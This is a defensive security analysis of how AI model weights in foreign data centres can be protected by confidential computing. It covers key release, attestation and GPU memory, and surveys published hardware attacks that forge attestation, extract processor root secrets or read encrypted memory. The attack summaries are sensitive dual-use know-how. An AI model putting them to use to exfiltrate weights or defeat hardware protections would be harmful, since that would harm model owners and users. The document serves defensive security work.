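Custody of the drives matters because someone may still be able to read them even though AWS cannot restore access. A drive can survive in a building that has lost its power, its network and the systems that kept track of the data. After a strike, firefighters, structural engineers, salvage crews and government investigators may have to enter the building when its cameras and electronic locks may not be working.

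If such a building had held an AI model, the drives would normally contain only encrypted weights, and the AI chips could be more valuable than the drives to a capable state. A model owner would normally notice a missing chip and investigate, but after a fire it might count the chip as destroyed. The state could then take the chip to a laboratory and try to extract its built-in secrets without time pressure. There is no evidence that anyone has done this with equipment from Amazon's buildings, which may not have contained such chips.

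### Building plans after the strikes

The strikes have made building in the Gulf more expensive but have not stopped it. EnterpriseAM reported in October that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects had generally continued, although insurance costs had risen sharply and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had caused some delays. G42's subsidiary Khazna now expects the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE in the fourth quarter of 2026, one quarter later than Al Mubarak forecast. In September, Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, of which $2 billion is new.

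Companies that have not yet committed are more hesitant. Tahir Gok, a consultant on digital infrastructure in the region, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about additional investment. He also warned against treating the war as the main factor, because investors are still waiting to see whether Gulf data centres can find enough customers.

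In late March Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a branch of the armed forces, published a list of 18 companies it might attack, including G42. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate UAE site, whose location was not public. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened any government or company that gives money, land or energy to AI firms that Iran accuses of helping its enemies.

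The UAE may move from one campus to a network of sites, partly in response to this threat. Reuters reports that officials are also considering underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. Other likely measures include blast-resistant concrete, jamming equipment and interceptors for drones and missiles. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told EnterpriseAM that such protection is possible but expensive, and makes the economics of building in the Gulf less certain. Before the war, he had argued against putting American AI data centres in the region.

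Defending a data centre against drones can give the host more access to the servers. Air-defence crews are likely to belong to the host state's armed forces, which would put its soldiers beside or inside the perimeter. Retrofitting a site brings in construction workers for months. Some operators may also keep more spare parts at hand to recover quickly from a strike, and somebody could alter those parts before they go into a server. Building underground helps with both problems, since it shelters the servers from drones and a tunnel with two entrances is easier to watch than a large hall with many.

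### How much a handful of cases can prove

A confirmed case proves that someone has used a particular route, which a threat analysis cannot do. In the NordVPN breach, for example, an intruder got in through a management account that the host had left open. But the breach does not show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many hosts left similar accounts open or how many intruders found them. Two of the five cases are weaker evidence of state access to servers, because the culprit in the jabber.ru interception is unknown and the Microsoft case involves no known misuse.

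The covert cases became public largely by luck. An intruder boasted on a message board, an interceptor forgot to renew a certificate, and an NSA contractor leaked his employer's documents. Careful attackers leave less evidence, so public cases probably over-represent careless ones. The targets were also smaller or less valuable than a leading AI model. A company guarding such a model would presumably choose its host more carefully than NordVPN did, but it would also attract better attackers. There are no figures from which to estimate whether its overall risk would be higher or lower.

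Disclosure can take years. The public learned of NordVPN's breach about 19 months after it happened, and of the NSA's newsletter almost four years after it was written. Leading AI companies have only recently begun to offer processing in countries such as the UAE. If a host had copied a model in the first month, the public might not learn of it until 2028 or later.

It is unknown whether a foreign host has ever copied a model's weights. Even if there were no public cases, that would be weak evidence that none had. For illustration, if seven thefts had taken place and each independently had a one in ten chance of becoming public, there would still be a 48 per cent chance (0.9⁷) that the public had heard of none. Experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had stayed secret, so the real chance of disclosure may be lower for states. A host's clean record is therefore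 a poor reason to trust it with readable weights.

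## How hardware encryption of model weights works and what it costs

Confidential computing is meant to reduce the need to trust the host operator. On AI servers, its protected area, the trusted execution environment (TEE), usually covers a whole virtual machine (a confidential virtual machine) and its attached GPUs.

The steps below follow a model from its owner in California to a leased server in Abu Dhabi. They combine Nvidia's published design for its own chips with a design in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

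### Encrypting the file at home

The model owner encrypts the weights with a data key before the file leaves California. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, the wrapping key, which stays on the owner's key server. The encrypted data key can be sent with the file because neither can be decrypted without the wrapping key.

The operator in Abu Dhabi stores the encrypted weights on its own disks. It can see the file's size and copy the file, but cannot read it without the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief might keep a copy for years, hoping that the key leaks or that quantum computers break the encryption. They also advise against using one key for many models, because weights are so large that the total could exceed what a cipher can safely encrypt under a single key.

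### Starting a protected machine

The operator now starts a confidential virtual machine on its own hypervisor. This requires a processor with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, the two main versions of the technology.

An AMD server processor contains a small separate processor that generates a random key for each virtual machine. It loads the key into the memory controller, the part of the chip that exchanges data with the memory modules, and the controller encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to main memory. The hypervisor cannot read the key. The key has 128 bits on AMD's Milan generation and 256 bits on later ones, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from Confidential.ai (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026).

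Encryption alone is not enough, because the hypervisor still decides which physical memory the virtual machine uses. It could, for example, replace encrypted data with an older copy and make the virtual machine act on it. AMD's hardware therefore checks memory accesses against a table to detect such swaps. Intel's TDX also encrypts the virtual machine's memory and detects tampering. It differs from AMD's system, but the weights take the same route in both.

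AMD uses deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore tell when a value changes and when it changes back. Asad and colleagues say that older AMD processors cannot hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, but current ones can. A device wired to the memory module can still read it.

The operator can inspect the software inside the confidential virtual machine before starting it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a general-purpose loader that contains no keys and nothing specific to the model.

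### Checking the chips and releasing the key

As the virtual machine starts, the processor begins its half of attestation by computing a fingerprint of the virtual machine's software, called a measurement. It then signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that traces back to a secret fixed in the chip during manufacture.

The GPU needs its own check, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how this happens on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU. The GPU combines its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a signing key, then signs a report of 64 measurements with it. A program inside the confidential virtual machine checks a chain of five certificates leading back to Nvidia, queries an Nvidia service to see whether any have been revoked, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's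 list of approved values.

The key release then takes four steps:

1. The virtual machine opens an encrypted connection to the owner's key server.
2. It creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and includes the public key in its signed attestation.
3. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with those the owner has approved.
4. If they match, the key server encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it back.

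Only the virtual machine has the private key that decrypts the reply, so an interceptor like the one in the jabber.ru case could relay the reply but could not read it. If the interceptor substituted its own public key for the virtual machine's, the processor's signature would no longer match.

### Moving the weights into the AI chip

The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory. The GPU cannot read this memory directly, so the virtual machine encrypts the weights again with a session key that the two share and puts them in a staging buffer in ordinary memory that both can access. The GPU then fetches the weights, decrypts them and stores them in a protected region of its HBM.

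An H100 has 32 of these session keys for bulk transfers, because each of its eight copy engines uses separate keys for each direction and for two levels of software privilege. The host operator can see the encrypted data in the staging buffer and how much of it there is. A firewall in the GPU stops the host from reading the protected region of the HBM.

| Stage | Key | Holder | What the host operator can see |
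|---|---|---|---|
| File on disk | Data key, encrypted with the wrapping key | Owner's key server | Encrypted file and its size |
| Virtual machine in main memory | Memory key | Processor | Its software at launch, timing and, on older AMD processors, ciphertext |
| Attestation | Signing keys | Processor and GPU | Signed reports it cannot alter unnoticed |
| Key release | Temporary private key | Confidential virtual machine | That an exchange took place |
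| Transfer to the GPU | Session keys | Virtual machine and GPU | Ciphertext, amounts and timing |
| Model running in HBM | None on Hopper and probably none on Blackwell | Nobody | Timing and power use |

### Whether the weights in HBM are encrypted

Descriptions of the last stage contradict each other. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes disguising the layout of weights in GPU memory, describes the HBM of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations as access-controlled but not encrypted. The chip reads the weights on every pass through the model, and encrypting each read would slow it too much. Gu and colleagues also say that code and data must be readable in GPU memory while the chip works on them.

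*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), however, describes model weights as encrypted in GPU memory. This is weak evidence that they are, because the paper measures speed and takes the security as given, and its list of what Blackwell encrypts includes the links and the command channel but not the HBM.

Nvidia's release notes for one Blackwell mode add to the confusion by saying that the GPU encrypts its traffic to and from "external video memory DRAM". Some Blackwell cards have memory chips on the circuit board, outside the GPU's package, and the phrase fits those better than HBM. The B200 and GB300, the Blackwell chips in large AI data centres, most likely hold weights unencrypted.

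It is unknown whether Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, encrypts its HBM. VentureBeat describes encryption of the links throughout a Rubin rack, but this does not imply that the memory is encrypted too. VentureBeat also reports that Rubin's HBM runs at about 22 terabytes a second, against about 8 for Blackwell, so an encryption engine would have to work almost three times as fast as one for Blackwell.

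| Nvidia generation | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU | Weights in HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Encrypted | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Unencrypted, behind access rules |
| Blackwell (B200, GB300) | Encrypted | Encrypted | Probably unencrypted, behind access rules |
| Rubin | Encrypted, according to VentureBeat | Encrypted, according to VentureBeat | Unknown |

Sources also disagree on a smaller point, whether the links between GPUs are encrypted. *CloakLM* describes them as encrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell. Gu and colleagues, citing an Nvidia presentation, say that Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves them unencrypted for speed. Their account is more specific and probably right. When a model is answering questions, these links mostly carry intermediate results, so leaving them unencrypted exposes users' data more than the weights.

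Unencrypted HBM mainly helps an attacker with a laboratory, who faces only the access rules and the packaging. The firewall already keeps administrators out. Gu and colleagues say that opening the package to probe HBM is difficult and very likely to destroy the chip. The attacker would also have to keep the chip running throughout, so even a host state would probably need several attempts.

### Looking inside Nvidia's system

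Nvidia publishes only an outline of its system, and much of the software is closed source. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed the rest by modifying Nvidia's open-source drivers, intercepting messages and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. Their server had eight H100 GPUs and AMD processors with SEV-SNP, but they could attach only one GPU to a confidential virtual machine.

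One test simulated a malicious administrator trying to read the GPU's control registers, which hold the settings and status information used to control the chip. The program made about 4.2 million reads, covering the whole register space. With protection on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned other values, and Nvidia does not document what most of them mean. The GPU needs some registers to stay open for routine management, so these values are not a known leak, but outsiders cannot rule one out.

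The researchers also traced six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the route for management commands, the GPU and driver encrypt the contents but leave the labels readable. An administrator can see which commands are active and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop them. On another route, the time a transfer takes reveals something about its size. When the GPU erases memory, the signal that it has finished is not protected against tampering.

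None of these findings let the researchers read any weights, but they had the least visibility into the route that carries the weights. Weights travel through CUDA, Nvidia's closed software for running calculations on its GPUs. The researchers had to infer how CUDA's transfers work from the keys it requested, and they marked the security of those transfers as unknown. They reported all their findings to Nvidia, but a model owner still has to rely on Nvidia's assurance that these transfers are secure.

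### Whom the model owner still has to trust

The model owner no longer needs to trust the hypervisor, but it must trust the companies that make the processor and the GPU. Those companies could have left a flaw in the hardware or firmware, or someone could have tampered with a part on its way to the data centre. An American model owner may still be better off, since AMD, Intel and Nvidia are American companies and the host is foreign.

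The makers' signing keys are especially valuable because someone who stole one could make an ordinary computer pass for a protected server, request the data key and decrypt the whole model. Asad and colleagues report that researchers have extracted the secret behind attestation from first-generation SEV-SNP processors by combining several firmware flaws.

The scheme can also fail at the key server, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss three places to run it. The easiest is the cloud provider's own key service, but then the provider, or anyone who takes over the owner's administrator account there, could change its rules and decrypt the weights. Running the key server on a machine the owner controls avoids this, but its builders have to get the attestation checks exactly right. The key server can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it.

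The host state cannot raid a key server kept in the owner's home country. The owner can log every request and keep the key server offline except when a server abroad needs to start. The owner can also refuse further keys after a suspicious repair, but cannot take back weights that a running machine has already decrypted. However, sending the key from the home country to a server abroad does not meet RAND's SL4 conditions, which call for a key that the TEE generates and never releases. Pattern Labs and Anthropic take this to mean a key server inside the TEE.

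The code inside the protected machine must also be free of exploitable errors, which attestation cannot guarantee because it proves only which program is running. A flaw in the software that reads users' questions could let an attacker run code inside the machine, where the weights are decrypted. If the owner fixes such a flaw, the key server must stop accepting the old version, or the operator could start that version and exploit it.

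Someone could also insert malicious code into the program while the owner is building it. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source code separately and check that they get identical files.

### What Anthropic's paper assumes about attackers

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the server's ordinary software, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The model owner, the customer and the service provider each treat the other two as potential attackers. These assumptions suit a leased server abroad, where the operator may be working for the host state.

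Their paper separates flaws in the underlying technology from mistakes in using it. The flaws include faulty chips, forged attestations and physical attacks such as freezing memory modules so that they keep their contents after the power goes off. The mistakes include careless key policies and leaving a debugging mode on. The paper notes that some of the flaws may fall outside what confidential computing is supposed to prevent.

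It also quotes an industry body, the Confidential Computing Consortium, which aims to make attacks by the machine's operator no longer "economically or logically viable". Making attacks expensive is a reasonable defence against a dishonest hosting company, but a weaker one against a state with a far larger budget.

### The limits that chip makers set

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its reference design for confidential virtual machines, states that people with privileged access to the host, storage, network or data centre should not be able to see model weights or keys "through normal platform control". The design does not cover physical attacks, a dishonest administrator of the key server, faulty software inside the virtual machine, or side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing from which an attacker can work out secret data. Nvidia's version for Kubernetes, a system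 for managing programs across many servers, has the same exclusions. Neither design stops the operator from switching the server off or cutting its network connection.

Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's SEV-SNP is designed to protect against whoever runs the hypervisor, but relies on whoever houses the running machine not to attack the chips or the memory wiring. In most data centres these are the same company. The protection therefore covers an operator's administrator typing commands and a technician handling a server that is switched off. It does not cover the same technician fitting an interposer to a server that will later run the model, a gap that matters more abroad than at home.

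Gu and colleagues describe a different threat model for the GPU. The attacker may watch the link between processor and GPU, replace firmware or remove the GPU, and only sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip are out of scope. Nvidia therefore means to defend against a device on the GPU's connector, whereas a device on an AMD server's memory slot is out of scope. But the weights pass through main memory before they reach the GPU, so an attacker can target the memory instead. Researchers have since built working attacks of this kind.

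### The cost in speed

Confidential computing on Blackwell can add very little overhead if engineers set it up well. Asad and Grunseid, also of Confidential.ai, ran models with and without protection on one server with Intel processors, TDX and eight B200 GPUs, keeping the disks, models and GPUs the same in each pair of tests.

| Model and task | GPUs | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
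| Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1 | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 | 1.7–2.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights, long answers | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 8 | 2.8–3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | 8 | 14.4% |
| Training a 41-billion-weight model | 8 | 13% |

The calculations hardly slow down. The delay comes from communication, including the instructions the processor sends to the GPU. Each instruction takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. One version of Qwen needed about 185 instructions for each step of its output, which would add about 2.2 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid measured 2.28 milliseconds. That model's output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

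Engineers can avoid most of this slowdown by sending the instructions in bundles. In a test program, bundling cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. The large loss on Qwen3-8B has a related cause. Standard software copies each result back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next step, but protection makes the GPU wait for the copy to finish. A software patch moves the copying so that it doesn't hold up the GPU.

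An owner can run a protected model "without code changes", as Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises, but on these figures the model could then lose a third of its speed. To make up a 35 per cent loss, the owner would need 54 extra servers for every 100, compared with three for a 3 per cent loss.

Encryption slows a model further when it runs on several GPUs, because the GPUs also encrypt the data they exchange. Splitting MiniMax-M2.7 across four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the slowdown and kept 94 per cent of the speed. The slowdown is greatest for short answers, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the question and a long answer spreads that delay over more words.

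Protection makes loading the weights much slower. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second to each protected GPU in one test and 3.5 in another, against 51.6 without protection. If eight GPUs load equal shares of a one-terabyte model at once, this takes 13 to 36 seconds instead of about two and a half. The server loads the weights only when it starts the model, so the delay is a minor nuisance.

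The figures come from a single server, and the largest model tested had 397 billion weights. Protection also blocks the fast method that GPUs in different servers use to exchange data directly. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of this, though it could matter for the largest models, which may run across several servers. They also left out the time that attestation takes. Nvidia reported minimal performance losses from its own tests in July 2026, using Qwen 3.5, but it has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the chips.

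### Who uses it for proprietary models

The clearest candidate for a proprietary model that relies on this protection is the version of Google's Gemini that customers can run in their own data centres. When Google and Nvidia announced it for Blackwell servers in April 2025, they presented Nvidia's confidential computing as a way to protect both the customer's data and the model. The customer owns the building and the machines, so Google has to rely on the hardware to keep its weights from the customer's administrators. The announcement is evidence that a leading AI company was willing to offer a proprietary model on these terms, but it doesn't show that the protection would stop a customer who attacked the hardware with laboratory equipment.

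Large cloud companies also sell the necessary parts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list confidential computing services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They also note that Amazon designed its Nitro system so that its own staff cannot log in to customers' machines. Amazon puts this promise in its service terms, and an outside security firm has reviewed it. A model owner that leases from a local operator may have to build an equivalent itself.

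It is unclear whether any laboratory protects its strongest models abroad in this way. Anthropic's paper presents a design and does not describe how the company runs Claude. OpenAI's announcement of Stargate UAE does not establish whether the servers in Abu Dhabi have this protection. To be useful, a laboratory's statement would have to specify the chips, the location of the key server and who can change that server's rules, because a system can use confidential computing and still let the host operator obtain the key.

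## Laboratory tests of attacks through administrative access

Researchers test confidential computing by acting as the administrator of their own servers, with full control of the ordinary software but without opening the case. They have broken the protection several times, mostly on AMD processors. The three AMD generations in these experiments are Milan (EPYC 7003, on sale since 2021), Genoa (EPYC 9004) and Turin (EPYC 9005, on sale since late 2024).

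### The root secret of a Milan processor

The most damaging result concerns Milan, the first chip generation with SEV-SNP. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the secret from which a Milan chip derives its attestation keys.

An AMD server processor signs its attestation reports with a key that depends on its firmware version and a root secret. The root secret is a 256-bit number stored in the chip's fuses, tiny links that the manufacturer burns to store permanent values. AMD's earlier designs used one key for all firmware versions, so an attacker could install old, flawed firmware, steal the key and then claim to be running any version.

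AMD's remedy was to derive each version's secret with a hash function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. In simplified form, version numbers run from 0 to 255, and the secret for version 255 is the root secret. Hashing the secret for one version gives the secret for the version below it, so the secret for version 10 is the root secret hashed 245 times. An attacker who breaks into version 10 can calculate the secret for version 9 but not for version 11. A model owner can therefore demand proof that a machine is running a recent version, which a machine still running flawed firmware cannot provide.

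Anyone with the root secret can calculate the secret for every version.

Shen and Qin reached it in two stages. In the first, which they call MilanLaunchy, they ran their own code on the small security processor inside the chip by using a flaw that AMD (2021) had listed in a bulletin without technical details. AMD cannot remove this flaw from existing chips because the faulty startup code is part of the silicon and Milan accepts old firmware. Instead, it raised the version number so that vulnerable firmware could not pass for updated firmware. Shen and Qin consider that remedy effective against the first stage alone.

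Milan prevents the firmware from reading the fuses that hold the root secret, but not from writing to them. In BadFuse, the second stage of their attack, Shen and Qin found two independent ways to use this write access to learn the secret.

The attacker needs full administrative rights over the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on its main circuit board. Shen and Qin replaced it through the BMC, which the operator of a leased server normally controls. Researchers had extracted such secrets from Milan chips in 2021, but they had to interfere with the chip's power supply. An administrator can use the software method from another building.

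### Why proof of an update may be worthless

Each chip has its own root secret, but an operator needs to extract only one. It could do this before leasing out the server, when no customer would notice the restarts, and then reinstall current firmware. Later it could send the model owner's key server a forged report that names the approved software and the latest firmware version. The signature would be valid, so the key server would release the data key to an unprotected machine, giving the operator the whole model.

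A separate check on the GPU would not prevent this. The data key goes to the virtual machine, and a genuine GPU attached to a fake virtual machine still produces a genuine report. Gu and colleagues point out that Nvidia's protection depends on the processor's confidential virtual machine, so anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

AMD's May bulletin, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), describes the first stage as a "legacy attack" that the company mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on modern firmware. The bulletin does not mention the extraction of the root secret. Shen and Qin had reported BadFuse to AMD on 8 April. According to their paper, AMD replied three weeks later that its internal expert saw no need for action, because an attacker has to use MilanLaunchy first.

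AMD did not dispute that the attack works. Its answer makes sense for a company that runs its own servers and keeps them updated, but a dishonest operator chooses which firmware to install and can go back to the old version for as long as the extraction takes.

Shen and Qin tested one model of Milan processor, the EPYC 7413. They found that Genoa and Turin have an extra check that stops the first stage, but they did not establish whether those chips also leave their fuses writable. If the fuses are writable, another way to run code on the security processor might expose the chips' root secrets as well. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a possible way to run such code on all three generations, though it requires physical access and AMD has released firmware to counter it.

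For a model owner the practical answer is simple. Its key server can reject every Milan chip, whatever version the chip claims to run.

### Fabricked, a flaw that new firmware closed

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) demonstrates an attack on SEV-SNP during server startup. The attacker controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's startup firmware, both of which AMD's design already treats as untrusted.

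The parts of an AMD processor exchange data over an internal network, and the startup firmware sets some of the network's routes. Researchers at ETH Zurich changed those routes so that some of the security processor's messages never reached main memory. The security processor therefore failed to set up the table that keeps the hypervisor out of protected memory, but behaved as though it had succeeded. The researchers could then read and alter a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports a success rate of 100 per cent.

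On an AI server, this would expose the data key, and the weights as they pass through main memory on the way to the GPU.

The team told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. AMD's advisory, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published in April, dates the fix for Turin to 26 November 2025 and the fixes for Milan and Genoa to December. It rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10 and counts only harm to data integrity, although the researchers say they could also read memory. Model owners should rely on the researchers' account of the damage, since they demonstrated the attack.

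With each fix, AMD published a value that updated machines show in their attestation reports. A model owner can set its key server to require this value, so that machines without the fix no longer receive keys. Applying the rule at once may disrupt service, because a server that has not yet received the update cannot start the model. AMD sends its firmware to server manufacturers, which then have to pass it on to operators.

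In an earlier case that followed the same course, Google's researchers found that AMD processors did not properly check signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor carries out operations, so an administrator could load malicious microcode. AMD released an update and made the update visible in attestation. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025), Google reported the flaw in September 2024, AMD fixed it in December and the public learned of it in February 2025.

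These repairs work only while the root secret stays secret. When AMD fixes a flaw, the model owner raises the minimum firmware version, which shuts out an attacker on old firmware. But an attacker with the root secret can also sign for the new version and any future version. The model owner then has to stop trusting the chip, and the operator has to buy another. If thousands of servers use the affected generation, that could mean replacing all their processors.

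### Working substitutes for a model

An attacker can also learn about protected data without decrypting memory. AMD's encryption is deterministic, so the hypervisor on an older processor can watch for repeated values.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, used these repeats to attack neural networks running under AMD SEV, the family of protections that includes SEV-SNP. They trained a separate neural network to turn a record of the repeats into weights for a substitute model. The attacker needs to know only the type of input the victim model accepts, such as chest X-rays, and the type of task it performs. For a task with two possible answers, one run of the victim model is enough, and the attacker never has to query it.

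The substitutes perform the victim model's tasks without copying its exact weights. Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, which scored between 77 and 97 per cent on tests of the same tasks. They used popular designs for classifying images and similar tasks, including a Transformer, which language models are also based on.

A frontier language model would be much harder to steal this way. When the number of possible answers is unknown, HyperTheft builds a separate substitute for each answer. A language model's vocabulary of words and word parts may have 100,000 entries, so this approach could need 100,000 substitutes. The victim models also ran on the CPU and kept their intermediate results in main memory. A large model does most of its work on GPUs, and the hypervisor cannot read the contents of their high-bandwidth memory. Although HyperTheft is good evidence that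 encrypted memory can leak a model's abilities, it is weak evidence that an administrator could copy a frontier model.

### Keys and passwords from encrypted memory

A decryption key is a much smaller target than a model, since a 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes.

*Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) showed that a hypervisor could extract such small secrets from SEV-SNP. The hypervisor is allowed to move a protected machine's encrypted data to another memory address, and the hardware re-encrypts it for that address. Because this encryption is also deterministic, the researchers could use the results to test guesses about the contents. They recovered encryption keys, users' passwords and parts of the operating system's memory. They did not attack an AI model, but a server that has just received a model's data key holds the same kind of secret in memory.

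Asad and colleagues say that ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory on newer AMD processors, closes the channel that HyperTheft used, if it is enabled. It should also stop Heracles, since that attack depends on reading the ciphertext. The virtual machine can require the feature before it runs, so the model owner does not have to trust the operator to enable it.

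AMD does not promise to close every indirect channel through which data can leak. AMD's *SNPeek*, a response to a toolkit for measuring such leaks, treats them as outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Another group recovered bytes of encryption keys from the processor's power readings, and AMD replied that a setting can block the hypervisor's access to those readings. A fully updated server could still leak data if its settings are wrong.

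### Reading prompts on Intel TDX

Intel's TDX blocks the simplest form of these attacks. Wilke explains in a University of Lübeck dissertation that TDX prevents software attackers from reading or writing the ciphertext, whereas SEV-SNP by itself prevents only writing.

TDX still shares the processor's cache, a small fast memory, with the hypervisor. In 2026 researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google published TDXRay, an attack that uses this shared cache to recover users' questions to a language model. Before a model processes a question, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of the text in a table. The pattern of lookups leaves traces in the cache, which an attacker who controlled the hypervisor could use to reconstruct questions word for word without breaking the encryption.

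TDXRay threatens users more than the model owner, because it does not reveal the model's weights. No single patch is likely to stop this kind of leak, because the processor's design relies on shared caches. The model owner can reduce the leak by rewriting the tokenizer so that its lookups no longer depend on the text.

Weights can leak through memory accesses too. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovered a neural network's weights from SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The leak came from activation functions, the simple calculations between a network's layers. Many popular machine-learning frameworks implement these functions with memory accesses that depend on the data. The paper recommends checking such software as strictly as cryptographic software.

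Researchers have published fewer attacks on TDX than on SEV-SNP, but this does not prove that TDX is safer. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of flaws in SEV-SNP and four in TDX. The Fabricked team also planned to examine Intel's processors but soon gave up, because Intel does not document how the processors check the internal network's settings. AMD publishes more about its system, which makes flaws easier for outsiders to find.

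| Attack | What the attacker obtained | Hardware | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | Root secret, forged attestation for any version | AMD Milan | No; the owner must reject the chips |
| Fabricked | Access to protected memory, forged attestation | AMD Milan, Genoa and Turin | Yes, by firmware in late 2025 |
| Heracles | Encryption keys and passwords | AMD processors with SEV-SNP | Ciphertext hiding on newer chips should stop it |
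| HyperTheft | Substitute weights for small models | AMD SEV | Yes, by ciphertext hiding on newer chips |
| TDXRay | Users' questions | Intel TDX | Probably needs changes to the model owner's software |
| Activation-function attack | A neural network's weights | Intel SGX | Needs changes to machine-learning software |

### An administrator facing updated hardware

None of these experiments copied a large model's weights from a GPU server. A careful model owner would accept only current processors with the latest firmware, require ciphertext hiding on AMD chips and reject Milan. This would close most of these routes to the data key and the weights, and an administrator would probably need a flaw that nobody has published. Confidential computing is therefore a substantial obstacle to a bribed employee who has no specialist help.

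It is harder to be confident about a host state, because it may know of flaws that the manufacturer does not. Published attacks suggest that such flaws exist. *RMPocalypse* (2025) broke SEV-SNP on every generation that then supported it. *Fabricked* followed, and *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another attack, in which the hypervisor tricks the security processor into writing data chosen by the attacker. Small teams at one university found all three. Even what RAND's scale classes as a standard state operation is far larger than these teams, and a host state can practise on chips from its own data centres.

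In October 2025, a model owner could have confirmed that its Turin servers had every available update, and Fabricked would still have worked on them. AMD had known about the flaw for two months and was preparing the fix. Turin had been on sale for about a year, and anyone who found the flaw before the Zurich team could have used it during that time.

It is unknown whether any state had found the flaw, or has a similar one today. A state might save such a flaw for a more valuable target, since each use risks discovery. But the risk is small when the state controls the host, because a software attack leaves no broken seal or missing part, and the key server cannot distinguish a forged attestation report from a genuine one.

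## Laboratory tests of attacks through physical access

Someone who can open a server can attach a device to the wiring between its processor and its memory modules. Several university groups have done this to servers running Intel's and AMD's versions of confidential computing. One group put the price of its equipment at up to $170,000 in 2020, while another spent less than $1,000 in 2025. The newer attacks exploit a compromise that chip makers accepted when they moved confidential computing from personal computers to servers.

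### Repeated values in encrypted memory

Intel and AMD servers encrypt protected memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. The example below uses invented ciphertexts to show a protected program writing "yes", then "no", then "yes" again to one address.

| Write | Data | Deterministic encryption | Encryption that changes with every write |
|---|---|---|---|
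| First | yes | 8F21 | 8F21 |
| Second | no | 30C7 | 30C7 |
| Third | yes | 8F21 | D94E |

With deterministic encryption, the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer without the key can tell when two writes are equal. If the observer learns from another source that one was "yes", the other must be "yes" too. An observer who collects enough of these matches has a dictionary for turning ciphertext back into data. Each dictionary works for only one address, because the encryption also depends on the address.

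The method also needs data with few possible values. These processors encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, and a block of 16 one-byte weights has 2¹²⁸ possible values (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), too many for anyone to compile a dictionary of them. Cryptographic keys are also too long to guess whole, but a program often uses its key a few bits at a time, and those bits have only a few possible values.

Intel's first version of SGX, for personal computers, did not have this weakness because its encryption varied with every write, as in the last column of the table (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). The processor kept a version number for each block of memory. These numbers also prevented replay, in which an attacker saves old ciphertext and puts it back later. If a program stores the number of password attempts left, for example, replaying an old value gives the attacker more attempts. The version numbers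 formed a tree, and the processor kept its top inside the chip, where an attacker could not replay it.

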